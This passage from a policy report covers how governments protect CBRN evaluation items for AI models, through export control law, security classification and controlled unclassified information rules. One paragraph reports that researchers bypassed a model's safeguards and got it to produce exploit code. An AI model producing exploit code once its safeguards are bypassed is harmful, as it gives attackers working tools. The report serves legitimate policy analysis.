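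| Deliberate leak from memory | Thompson | Clearance and network records | Access only to assigned files, with alerts for unusual searches |

Most of the remedies limit what one person can open or copy, and few depend on judging character. This is only weak evidence for spending on access limits before background checks, because the table lists only failures. Clearance checks may have turned away a dozen people like Martin, and none of them would appear in it.

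### Limits of the case evidence

Undetected leaks are missing from the record, and the way these cases came to light suggests that there are some. In nearly every case except Thompson's, somebody who had the material drew attention to it. Journalists found Scale's files, Lapsus$ advertised Mercor's, newspapers published Snowden's documents, a blogger wrote about Leibowitz's, and the outlet that received Winner's contacted the government. Only in Thompson's case do the owner's records seem to have played a large part in raising the alarm.

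A person who wanted an answer key to make a weapon would keep quiet about having it. Martin, who published nothing, came closest to this behaviour and went unnoticed for longer than anyone else. The leaks that matter most for CBRN material are therefore probably the least likely to become public.

The cases also cannot provide a leak rate, because there is no count of the contractors who never leaked. About four million people hold US security clearances, and five well-known cases among them do not show that cleared people leak often. Two bad years at Scale and Mercor also do not show that data vendors are worse. The NSA keeps detailed records of who opens which files, and a vendor that shares files by public link does not, so the two would detect very different fractions of their leaks.

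A clean record is also weak evidence when the group is small. Fourteen suppliers appear in the British, American and European contracts described earlier. Suppose none has ever leaked a CBRN item. If each had a 19% chance of doing so, the chance of seeing no leaks would be 0.81^14, or about 5%. So even with fourteen clean records, we could not confidently rule out a leak rate of almost one in five, and that is on the generous assumption that somebody would have noticed every leak.

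Accounts of what was lost are often unreliable because thieves have reason to exaggerate and victims have reason to play things down. In December 2024 a ransomware group claimed to have stolen data from Deloitte's British firm, which signed its £950,000 chemical and biological testing contract two months later. Deloitte replied that the claim concerned a single client's system outside its own network. Secrecy makes the harm even harder to assess. The judge who sentenced Leibowitz said he had no idea what the documents contained or what damage they had done.

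Few if any public cases concern CBRN evaluation items. The closest are the filter failure at Anthropic, which exposed a model's answers rather than a test, and the Iraqi document archive, which a government put online itself. This scarcity is hard to interpret because governments have been buying these tests only since about 2024, which has left little time for leaks, and because an agency that lost an answer key would have good reason not to announce it, since the news would send people looking for copies.

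## Export control law

Export control law applies to everyone who handles an evaluation item, including a freelance translator who has never signed anything with the government. Governments wrote it mainly to keep goods such as machine tools and chemicals away from foreign weapons programmes, but it also covers information, and showing a document to one person can count as an export. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its multilingual brief that evaluation prompts may fall under American export rules or their foreign equivalents, which would limit who can read and review them, but the brief doesn't explain how to determine whether a prompt is covered. Under US law, this depends on what the item contains, whether an exemption applies, who receives it and whether the law requires a licence for that person's country.

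### Whether the item contains controlled technology

Three sets of U.S. rules could cover a CBRN item. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover dual-use products and the know-how behind them. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons, including chemical warfare agents, and the technical data needed to make or operate them. The Energy Department's rules in 10 CFR Part 810 cover technology for producing special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. BIS's *Part 734* excludes from the EAR anything that another department controls exclusively, so a contractor has to check ITAR and Part 810 first.

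Most biological items and many chemical ones, if controlled at all, will fall under the EAR. The EAR control "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and do not cover information outside that definition. A table of test scores is therefore outside the EAR, and a threat model that only describes where beginners fail probably is too.

The Commerce Control List sets out controlled technology in numbered entries. Entry 1E351 covers technology for disposing of certain chemicals, pathogens and toxins, according to an online copy of the list (Base, *ECCN 1E351*). Entry 1E001, in the same source, is more important for evaluations because it covers technology for developing or producing these materials. The United States agreed on most of these controls with the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinate their chemical and biological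 export rules, which had 43 members when the Federal Register (2023) described it.

A general note to the list limits these entries to information peculiarly responsible for the features that make the product controlled. If the list named sourdough bread, an explanation of how to keep a sourdough starter alive would probably be covered, but advice on cleaning a mixing bowl would not, because every baker needs it. Much of the help a beginner wants in a laboratory is similarly general.

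Technology subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. It usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or is meant for a forbidden use. A contractor who can't tell how an item is classified can ask BIS to classify it, or ask the State Department whether ITAR applies. It would be more efficient for the government commissioning a test to settle these questions once, before it hires anyone, than to leave a translation agency to guess.

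### Published information and fundamental research

Even listed technology is exempt if it is unclassified and someone has made it available to the public with no restriction on passing it on, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. A manuscript sent to a journal's editors and reviewers also qualifies if its authors intend it to become public. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), makes exceptions to this exemption for some encryption software and for certain files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, but none for pathogens or chemical agents.

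A contractor might need a licence to email one of its answer keys to a translator in another country, but posting all forty on a public website would take them outside the EAR. Posting them would presumably break its contract.

The exemption for fundamental research is less useful to contractors. It covers work whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and only if they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A test that is deliberately kept private does not meet this condition. Once a researcher or company decides to restrict the results, any technology in them becomes subject to the EAR.

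Facts that are already public stay exempt from export controls when someone copies them into a confidential answer key. But if an expert adds an unpublished technique learned from experience, that addition may not be exempt, even if the rest of the key comes from published sources. Tests on subjects on the control list are therefore most likely to need a licence when their answers cannot be found online.

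### Who receives the item

Sending technology out of the United States by any means is an export. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. Letting someone read the technology or explaining it to them aloud is a release. Giving someone a password also needs authorisation if the giver knows it will lead to an unauthorised release.

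The EAR and ITAR use different tests for a person's nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR counts every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, plus any permanent residency. An annotator who was born Iranian and later became Canadian is Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Iranian under ITAR. A contractor therefore needs more than a copy of someone's current passport, and an annotation platform that finds its own workers may not have asked them about other citizenships or permanent residency.

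Whether a deemed export needs a licence depends on the technology's control list entry and the recipient's country. For chemical and biological technology, the requirements are generally lightest for members of the Australia Group. Poland is a member and Brazil is not, so sharing the same document with a Polish colleague and a Brazilian one may require different treatment. ITAR is stricter and requires approval or a specific exemption for nearly every country.

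American rules still apply to technology after it leaves the country. FutureHouse, the San Francisco organisation that wrote biology evaluations for the British government, would have been exporting any listed technology it sent to London. If the British then passed it to an agency in a third country, that would be a "reexport", also covered by the EAR. If the agency showed it to a translator from a fourth country, that would be a "deemed reexport". The EAR waive the licence requirement for deemed reexports to many foreign employees. But where sending the technology to the translator's own country would need a licence, the main waivers cover only permanent staff and contract workers who work full-time and exclusively for one employer, so a freelancer with several clients would not qualify.

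Foreign technology that incorporates controlled US technology also falls outside the EAR if the US part makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for the most heavily sanctioned countries, and the owner first files a one-time report. Suppose a European test has forty questions that each cost the same to write. If ten are American, the test is at the 25% limit and generally outside the EAR, but an eleventh would put it over. Because the calculation is based on monetary value, answer keys of equal value count the same however difficult the steps they cover.

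### Encrypted storage

Under a rule that took effect in 2016, a contractor may store an encrypted test on a server in another country without this counting as an export. The test must be unclassified, and the contractor must not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be equally effective. It must also be end-to-end, which means that the data stays unreadable from sender to recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.

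That last condition excludes many of the online services that evaluation contractors use. A backup service qualifies if only the contractor has the key, but annotation platforms, translation programs and grading models need readable text. The encryption rule does not help if one of those three runs on foreign servers, although the contractor can usually choose servers in the United States.

Foreign administrators may still have access to files kept on domestic servers. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. There has therefore probably been no release to a foreign engineer who could open the files but never does. The contractor needs access records to show that the engineer never opened them.

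### Helping a weapons programme

Some export rules depend on what the recipient will do with the information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* prohibits exporting any item subject to the EAR without a licence if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design or make chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. The rule covers both listed and unlisted technology, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply. BIS must refuse a licence if the export would make a material contribution to such weapons.

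A companion rule forbids Americans anywhere in the world from performing "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist a chemical or biological weapons programme (eCFR). The forbidden help can include passing on items that are not subject to the EAR, so sharing a published paper might count. Similar rules cover nuclear weapons and missiles, with exceptions for some countries.

End-use rules come closest to addressing the danger because they depend on how an item will be used, not on whether it is on a list. But they apply only if a person knows that the item will be used for weapons or is aware that this is highly probable. An annotator who sells an answer key to a known weapon maker therefore breaks them, but a project manager who shares the key through a public link, with no particular recipient in mind, does not.

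BIS can also notify a company that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk of reaching a weapons programme, and the company then needs a licence for it. A government worried about a dangerous but unlisted set of test items could use such a notice to stop the set from going abroad, without waiting for a change to the control list.

### European and British law

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has a list much like the American one, because EU countries and the United States belong to the same international groups. Emailing listed technology out of the EU is an export, and so is making it available online or reading it over the telephone to someone outside the EU. Only the most sensitive items need a licence to move between member states. Each country issues its own licences.

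EU law has no deemed-export rule. A contractor in Berlin can show a listed item to a Brazilian employee who lives there without seeking authorisation. The main exception depends on residence rather than citizenship. It covers "technical assistance", such as instruction, advice or training, given to a resident of a non-EU country who is in the EU temporarily. Even then, the contractor needs a licence only if the authorities have warned that the assistance relates to a listed product with a possible weapons use, or if they decide a licence is necessary after the contractor reports, as the law requires, that it knows of such a use.

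Britain combines its own Export Control Order 2008 with rules it inherited from the EU. Sending listed technology abroad electronically needs a licence, including to EU countries since Brexit, although general licences cover many such transfers. As in the EU, sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the country usually needs no licence. But a transfer within Britain needs one if the sender knows, or officials have warned, that the technology may be meant for weapons of mass destruction and may be used abroad. This applies to British as well as foreign recipients, whereas the American deemed-export rule covers only foreign nationals.

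Britain is stricter than the United States about what counts as public. HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), a guide from an association of university export control staff, warns that an intention to publish is not enough to make information public. A British author who sends a paper with controlled data to a foreign journal may need a licence, whereas an American author probably would not.

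### One item, three recipients

To see the difference, suppose all three jurisdictions added sourdough production to their control lists. A contractor wants a Portuguese translation of the question about the dense, gummy loaf, whose answer key includes the baker's unpublished trick. The possible translators are a citizen who works in the contractor's office, a Brazilian colleague who lives in the same city but is not a permanent resident, and an agency in São Paulo.

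| Recipient | Contractor in the US | Contractor in the EU | Contractor in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen in the office | No export | No export | No export |
| Brazilian colleague in the office | Deemed export to Brazil | No export | No export |
| Agency in São Paulo | Export to Brazil | Export to Brazil | Export to Brazil |

The table assumes that nobody knows of or suspects any link to a weapons programme. It shows where an export takes place; whether that export needs a licence then depends on the list entry and the country. The American contractor would normally need the same licence to share material with its Brazilian colleague as with the Brazilian agency, even though only the colleague works under its supervision and on its computers. It would no longer need a licence for the colleague from the day the colleague obtained a green card.

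The result also depends on the content. Without its answer key, the question contains no production technology, so the contractor could send it to any of the three recipients. If the trick had appeared in a cookbook, the answer key would be exempt too.

The table does not measure how likely each candidate is to leak the item. The citizen could post it on a public website that evening. No export would have taken place before then, and afterwards the item might count as published for an American contractor.

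### Ron Fouchier's manuscript

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a scientific text needs an export licence. The best-known case concerns Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, whose team altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier submitted a paper on the work to the American journal *Science* in 2011. While a US biosecurity board reviewed it, the Dutch government concluded that sending the revised manuscript to the journal would be an export of listed technology under the EU rules of the time.

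Erasmus applied under protest for a licence in April 2012 and received it within days, and *Science* published the paper that June. The hospital then went to court over whether it had needed the licence. It argued that the paper was basic scientific research and that its methods were already in the public domain, either of which would have made it exempt.

In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the research had a practical aim, so it was not basic research under the regulation. It also held that Fouchier's team had gone beyond the published methods by choosing and combining them in a new way. In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set this judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Erasmus had needed a licence.

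The case therefore left no binding rule, but the Haarlem court's reasoning would matter a good deal for evaluation items. Test writers often assemble published steps into a sequence that nobody has written down in one place. If selecting and combining published methods creates new technology, an answer key could need a licence even when each fact in it is public. That approach would address the way hazard compounds across a collection better than the usual reading of the American exemption does. It would also make the legal status of many ordinary review articles uncertain, which is one reason virologists objected to the ruling.

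The Dutch government's demand for an export licence did little to contain the information. The licence took days to get, and the paper became public about two months later. In the meantime, Fouchier could have discussed every detail with colleagues in Rotterdam, and probably with most in Germany, without a licence.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Fouchier's case concerned a finished text, but testers also use models that write new text on request. In June 2026, the US government treated access to two models as something a company could export.

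Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and in one case produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that less capable models could do the same.

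On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that this requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

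BIS used an "is informed" letter, a usually private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but never nearly this broadly.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but kept the requirement for Fable 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the first letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*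 quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that deemed exports no longer needed a licence either. But *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

The most important objection lawyers raised was that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export so long as the user received no technology or source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

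Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. It compares a model to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which skilled people can sometimes turn back into source code with a lot of work. The EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

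The letter's legal grounds also fit its scope poorly. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was a rule against helping military intelligence services in specified countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown observes that the letter also did not identify any controlled product whose development, production or use required the models.

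No court ruled on any of this. Legion, a litigation-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Commerce has since extended its rules to cover remote access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on advanced chips and servers in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, from 19 November, data centres need a licence to use such chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under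 US arms embargoes. Renting a server is different from asking a finished model a question, so the dispute over the June letter remains open.

### What the letter means for testers

The concern behind the letter was hacking, but a similar order could halt a CBRN evaluation. A London contractor halfway through testing an American model would lose access overnight, and an American contractor would have to take its foreign red-teamers off the work. The restriction could also reach vendors that never log in to the model directly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected customers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that foreign contractors might use a controlled model through another tool that sends it requests. A grading program or translation platform could send such requests without its users noticing.

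Developers may get better at applying such orders selectively. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. A later order might then exclude foreign testers but let American testers continue, which would most hamper tests that need native speakers of other languages.

A second legal theory for CBRN work does not require an order. Rozenshtein argues that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review notes that this would avoid the question of whether access is a release, because the user plainly receives the answer. If a model explains how to produce a listed toxin, and the explanation is not already public, a foreign red-teamer who reads it may have received a deemed export. The EAR also require authorisation for causing a release "to yourself", so the red-teamer might be the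 one who violated them.

Even after the model has replied, it is hard to tell whether its answer repeats published work or combines it into something new, a question the Dutch courts left open. A cautious contractor would plan for the most sensitive answer a session might produce, and either obtain licences in advance or choose testers whose nationality makes licences unnecessary.

### How well the law fits

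Export law would have done little to prevent the leaks described earlier. The five people with clearances were Americans, as holders of US clearances nearly always are, so giving them access was not an export. Scale AI's public links could have exported technology if the files had contained any, but the company could not have known which countries it went to. The hackers who stole from Mercor would not have applied for an export licence. The risk of prosecution might have made the two companies more careful, which is probably the law's main value in preventing accidents.

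Nationality is a crude but relevant measure of risk. A foreign government can put pressure on a citizen whose family still lives there, and it may refuse to extradite someone who leaks. But for a multilingual test, the best-qualified reviewer of a Korean answer key is often a Korean scientist. If the rules make that person too difficult to hire, the contractor may turn to an American translator who knows less chemistry and is less able to recognize which sentences are dangerous. Some American rules consider more than nationality. One waiver for foreign employees overseas takes into account whether they regularly travel to arms-embargoed countries or receive a salary from them, which is better evidence of risk than birthplace.

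The list is an equally crude guide to hazard. A threat model and a full set of questions without keys are grade 3 material on the scale above, but most of their content is probably not "technology", so a contractor could legally email them almost anywhere. A transcript that leads a beginner through several hard steps is grade 4, even if every step is ordinary laboratory technique that no entry mentions. Conversely, an unpublished but trivial detail about a listed toxin may need a licence even though it would help nobody. BIS can temporarily add unlisted technology to a holding category, which Mayer Brown suggests it might use for AI models, but someone must first recognise the danger and describe it in general terms.

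The published-information exemption causes the most trouble with collections of public facts. At least on the usual American reading, the facts still count as published after a contractor organizes them, even though that organization may be what a beginner lacks. Removing the exemption would be worse, because every textbook and journal would then need legal review. Governments therefore have to protect such collections by other means.

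A contractor should record an item's export classification separately from its hazard grade and apply the stricter of the two to each recipient. Even when a file needs no export licence, the contractor still has to decide whether a translator, for example, should see the answer key. A low hazard grade is no defence to a charge of exporting a file without a required licence.

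## Security classification, clearances and controlled unclassified information

Classification is one way to protect collections of public facts, which export law leaves largely unprotected. Once officials classify an answer key, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it. A clearance is a government's formal decision, after background checks, that a person or firm may receive classified information. The need-to-know rule limits each clearance holder to the information their task requires. These two requirements exclude many of the people who write, translate and run evaluations, so governments also have weaker categories for sensitive material that they don't classify.

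### How officials classify information

In the United States, Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classifying information. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if somebody produced it for the government. The information must also concern one of eight subjects, which include the development, production and use of weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to describe how its disclosure would damage national security. The official classifies it as Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

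Contractors don't decide what is classified. They mark documents by following a classification guide from the agency. If a contractor writes something that seems to need classifying and no guide covers it, the contractor has to protect the text and send it to an agency with the right authority, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals a relationship that no single fact reveals. They could classify the set of forty fermentation questions while leaving each question unclassified.

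The ownership condition seriously limits what officials can classify. SecureBio already had its Virology Capabilities Test when NIST placed an order with the organization in October 2025. The government doesn't own that test, so officials couldn't ordinarily classify it, even if it were much more hazardous. They could classify a similar test that SecureBio wrote under the order. The same scientists may therefore have two sets of questions under quite different rules.

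Classifying a test also limits where it can run. Typing a classified question into an ordinary online model discloses it to the developer, so the government needs a copy of the model on an approved system, which is slow to arrange. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, question a Claude model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic's engineers later built a filter for nuclear questions from a list of warning signs that the agency could share, without needing the classified questions.

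### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Most information stays unclassified until an official classifies it, but nuclear weapons data are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it or removed it from the category. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that such information is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who creates it or how. The implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* apply to anyone who might generate it, with or without a clearance.

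Unlike export law, the definition has no exception for published information, so a contractor can't assume that a nuclear item falls outside it just because the sources are public. The Energy Department has declassified a great deal, and a question from a standard physics textbook is very unlikely to cause trouble. The risk grows when an expert combines sources, fills a gap by calculation or decides which of two conflicting accounts is right. Writing a good answer key often involves all three.

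The author may also be unable to find out where the boundary lies, since many of the detailed classification guides are themselves classified. Cleared scientists can read the guides, but the department tells them not to comment on the accuracy of classified information that appears in public, because confirming it can reveal as much as the original claim. A cleared physicist who marks an uncleared colleague's answer as correct may therefore turn a plausible guess into a classified document.

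The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had used unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and no appeals court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. A contractor is in a weaker position than the magazine was, since its contract may forbid publication and it needs the government's goodwill to win more work.

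It makes sense to arrange an Energy Department review before anyone writes nuclear items, or to leave questions about weapons design to the department's own laboratories. If officials discover Restricted Data after an item has been through a translation agency and a cloud host, somebody has to find and clean every computer that held it. A transcript could require the same cleanup. Princeton CITP argues that the Restricted Data rules may well apply to AI, in which case a model's reply could be Restricted Data even if the tester's question was not.

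Contractors should also be careful with old labels. "Formerly Restricted Data" is still classified despite its name, according to FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, and the U.S. Code allows officials to restore information to the Restricted Data category.

The doctrine doesn't cover chemical or biological items, or most radiological ones. A biologist who writes a dangerous answer key at home, with no government contract, has not created anything classified.

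### How an American firm receives classified work

A firm can get a facility clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for a particular piece of work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles this for most agencies, then decides whether to grant the clearance. The decision concerns the company as well as its premises. The firm signs a security agreement and appoints a security officer and a manager responsible for insider threats. Its most senior managers also need personal clearances.

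DCSA also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. The firm fills in a form about its foreign shareholders, directors, debts, income and contracts, so a vendor like Mercor would have to disclose its Chinese clients. Foreign money doesn't automatically disqualify a company. If a foreign investor holds a small stake, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified matters may be enough. A foreign parent company may have to hand control of its American subsidiary to cleared US citizens.

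In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending this review to firms that handle no classified information. According to the National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), the proposal would cover defence contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, exempt most commercial services, and require firms to report important changes of ownership within three business days. It wouldn't affect NIST's five suppliers, because NIST is a civilian agency and its orders are capped at $3 million.

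Each classified contract comes with a security specification, DD Form 254, which states the classification level of the material, where the firm may keep it and which guides apply. The contractor prepares another for every subcontractor that will have access to classified material, so officials can trace the material through the subcontractors much more easily than in the European or British contracts described earlier. A standard contract clause, 52.204-2, makes the security rules binding. It will become 52.240-4 if the government adopts a proposal described in Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*.

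Employees then apply for personal clearances through the firm. They list their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials weigh the results against thirteen guidelines covering concerns such as foreign influence and financial problems. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue afterwards. The Energy Department has its own clearances, L and Q, for access to Restricted Data.

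A clearance makes someone eligible to see material at a certain level but doesn't entitle them to see all of it. The contractor has to enforce need-to-know, usually through file permissions. Several of the cleared leakers described earlier could open much more than their work required.

### How long clearances take and what they cost

In late 2024, DCSA took about eight months on average to complete a contractor's first Top Secret clearance and four to five months for Secret, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. FutureHouse had eight weeks to produce its biology evaluations for the British government. On that timetable, an American agency could use only people who already had clearances. In a twelve-month contract, a specialist who needed Top Secret would typically miss the first eight months.

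The US government pays for the investigation, which costs roughly $5,000 for Top Secret and a few hundred dollars for Secret. The firm pays for its security officer, its approved storage and the time its staff spend waiting. A chemist on $150,000 a year earns $100,000 during an eight-month wait, and a small firm may have no unclassified work to give that person.

The British government's vetting agency has aimed to finish most Security Checks, the level for regular access to SECRET material, within 25 days, and most Developed Vetting, the level for TOP SECRET, within 95 days. It has often missed these targets. British clearance may still be practical for a one-year evaluation contract, but probably not for an eight-week one.

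### British and European categories

Britain has three classifications: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL covers nearly all everyday government work. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within that level for information that needs extra care and that staff should share only with people who need it. To handle this information, a contractor normally needs only to meet the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which consists of checks on identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. An answer key marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE could therefore go to somebody who has passed little more than the checks a careful employer makes when hiring.

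A British firm that keeps SECRET material on its own premises needs a facility clearance. The department that owns the material sends the firm a security aspects letter, which identifies the sensitive parts of the contract and serves much the same purpose as the American DD Form 254.

The EU institutions have four classification levels, from RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED up to TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET. They rely on member states to vet people and firms. Access to the lowest level requires a need-to-know and a security briefing, but no personal clearance. Sensitive non-classified information falls below these four levels, and the Commission protects it through its own handling rules and contracts. This category seems the best fit for evaluation tools that are to be "private to the Commission", although the tender notice doesn't use the term "sensitive non-classified".

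A higher marking could delay the Commission's three-year CBRN lot by months. FAR.AI, which leads the consortium, and its partner SecureBio are both American. If the Commission classified the work as CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL, the second-lowest level, both companies would need clearances from the US authorities under an EU-US agreement.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU institutions |
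|---|---|---|---|
| Category for sensitive but lower-level material | Controlled unclassified information | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | Sensitive non-classified |
| Usual personal check for it | Whatever the contract requires | Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Whatever the contract requires |
| Who grants higher clearances | DCSA for most contractors | The government's vetting agency | Member states |
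| Main obstacle for a foreign expert seeking clearance | Citizenship | Too few years of residence in Britain | Finding a national authority that can vet them |

### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI), the American category in the table, is probably the most important for CBRN evaluations, because NIST's centre does unclassified work. CUI is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Ward & Berry's *The FAR Overhaul’s CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking* traces the programme to a 2010 executive order and describes the result as a patchwork, in which the Defense Department wrote its own contract rules and civilian agencies improvised.

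A document is CUI only if an official can find a category for it, however dangerous it is. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) gives export-controlled technical data as a common example. An answer key about producing a listed toxin would therefore qualify if somebody wrote it for the government and no exemption applied. A threat model that describes where beginners fail might have no obvious category, although it is grade 3 material on the scale above. The CUI programme therefore has some of the same gaps as export law. Information that a firm created for itself and keeps on its own systems isn't CUI, so SecureBio's older tests also fall outside this programme.

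Staff don't need a clearance to see CUI, only a "lawful government purpose", which is easier to satisfy than need-to-know. Foreign nationals may handle it unless an agency has added a restriction or export law requires a licence. This is an advantage for multilingual tests, but it also means that a CUI marking alone won't give officials a list of the people who have read an answer key, so the contract has to require one.

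### What SP 800-171 requires

CUI on a contractor's computers usually comes under NIST's Special Publication 800-171. The Defense Department still uses the second revision, which has 110 requirements. Among other things, a firm must limit access to authorised users, require more than a password to log in, encrypt files, keep activity logs, wipe old drives and plan for incidents. The third revision, published in May 2024, reorganises the requirements into 17 families. Mayer Brown notes that it also adds some, such as keeping a software inventory.

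The standard would have addressed some past leaks much better than others. Scale AI's public links would have broken the basic rule on authorised access. But a firm could have met all 110 requirements and still installed the altered version of LiteLLM that led to Mercor's breach. The standard requires defences against malicious software and prompt correction of known flaws, but these measures are of little use in the first 40 minutes, before anyone knows there is a problem.

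### The Defense Department's certification programme

For years defence contractors mostly assessed themselves against SP 800-171. The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether their assessments were accurate. The programme has three levels: Level 1 covers basic protection of ordinary contract information, Level 2 covers the 110 requirements for CUI, and Level 3 adds further protection against skilled attackers. At Level 2 some firms assess themselves and others need an accredited outside assessor. Government staff carry out Level 3 assessments.

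The contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on 10 November 2025 and began with a phase of mostly self-assessment. Phase 2, due a year later, would have made outside assessments a general requirement for contracts involving CUI. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended Phase 2 and began a 60-day review. A companion memo told officials to remove the outside and government assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. Contractors must still protect CUI, and the department enforces this duty through self-assessments and some government-led assessments.

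Officials gave cost as the main reason for the suspension. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, puts an outside assessment at $30,000 to $50,000 per company and consultants' time to prepare the documents at another $40,000 to $70,000. The total of $70,000 to $120,000 is 21% to 36% of the $331,800 order that SecureBio received from NIST. PreVeil has an incentive to make documentation look expensive because it sells a cheaper alternative, but even the assessment alone would be a large expense for a firm with one or two such orders.

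There were also too few assessors. Around 100 were available in May, but experts wanted thousands, as Host reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026). The review had received more than 1,100 responses by September. Over half of the respondents supported the pause, and companies also complained that officials marked CUI inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

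Some of the costs they described did not come from certification. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security firm's summary of news reports, lists software licences, specialised systems and uncertainty about what needed protection. Firms would face most of these costs even without an outside assessor, because the underlying standard has applied to them for years. Suspending the assessments therefore saves them less than the headline figures.

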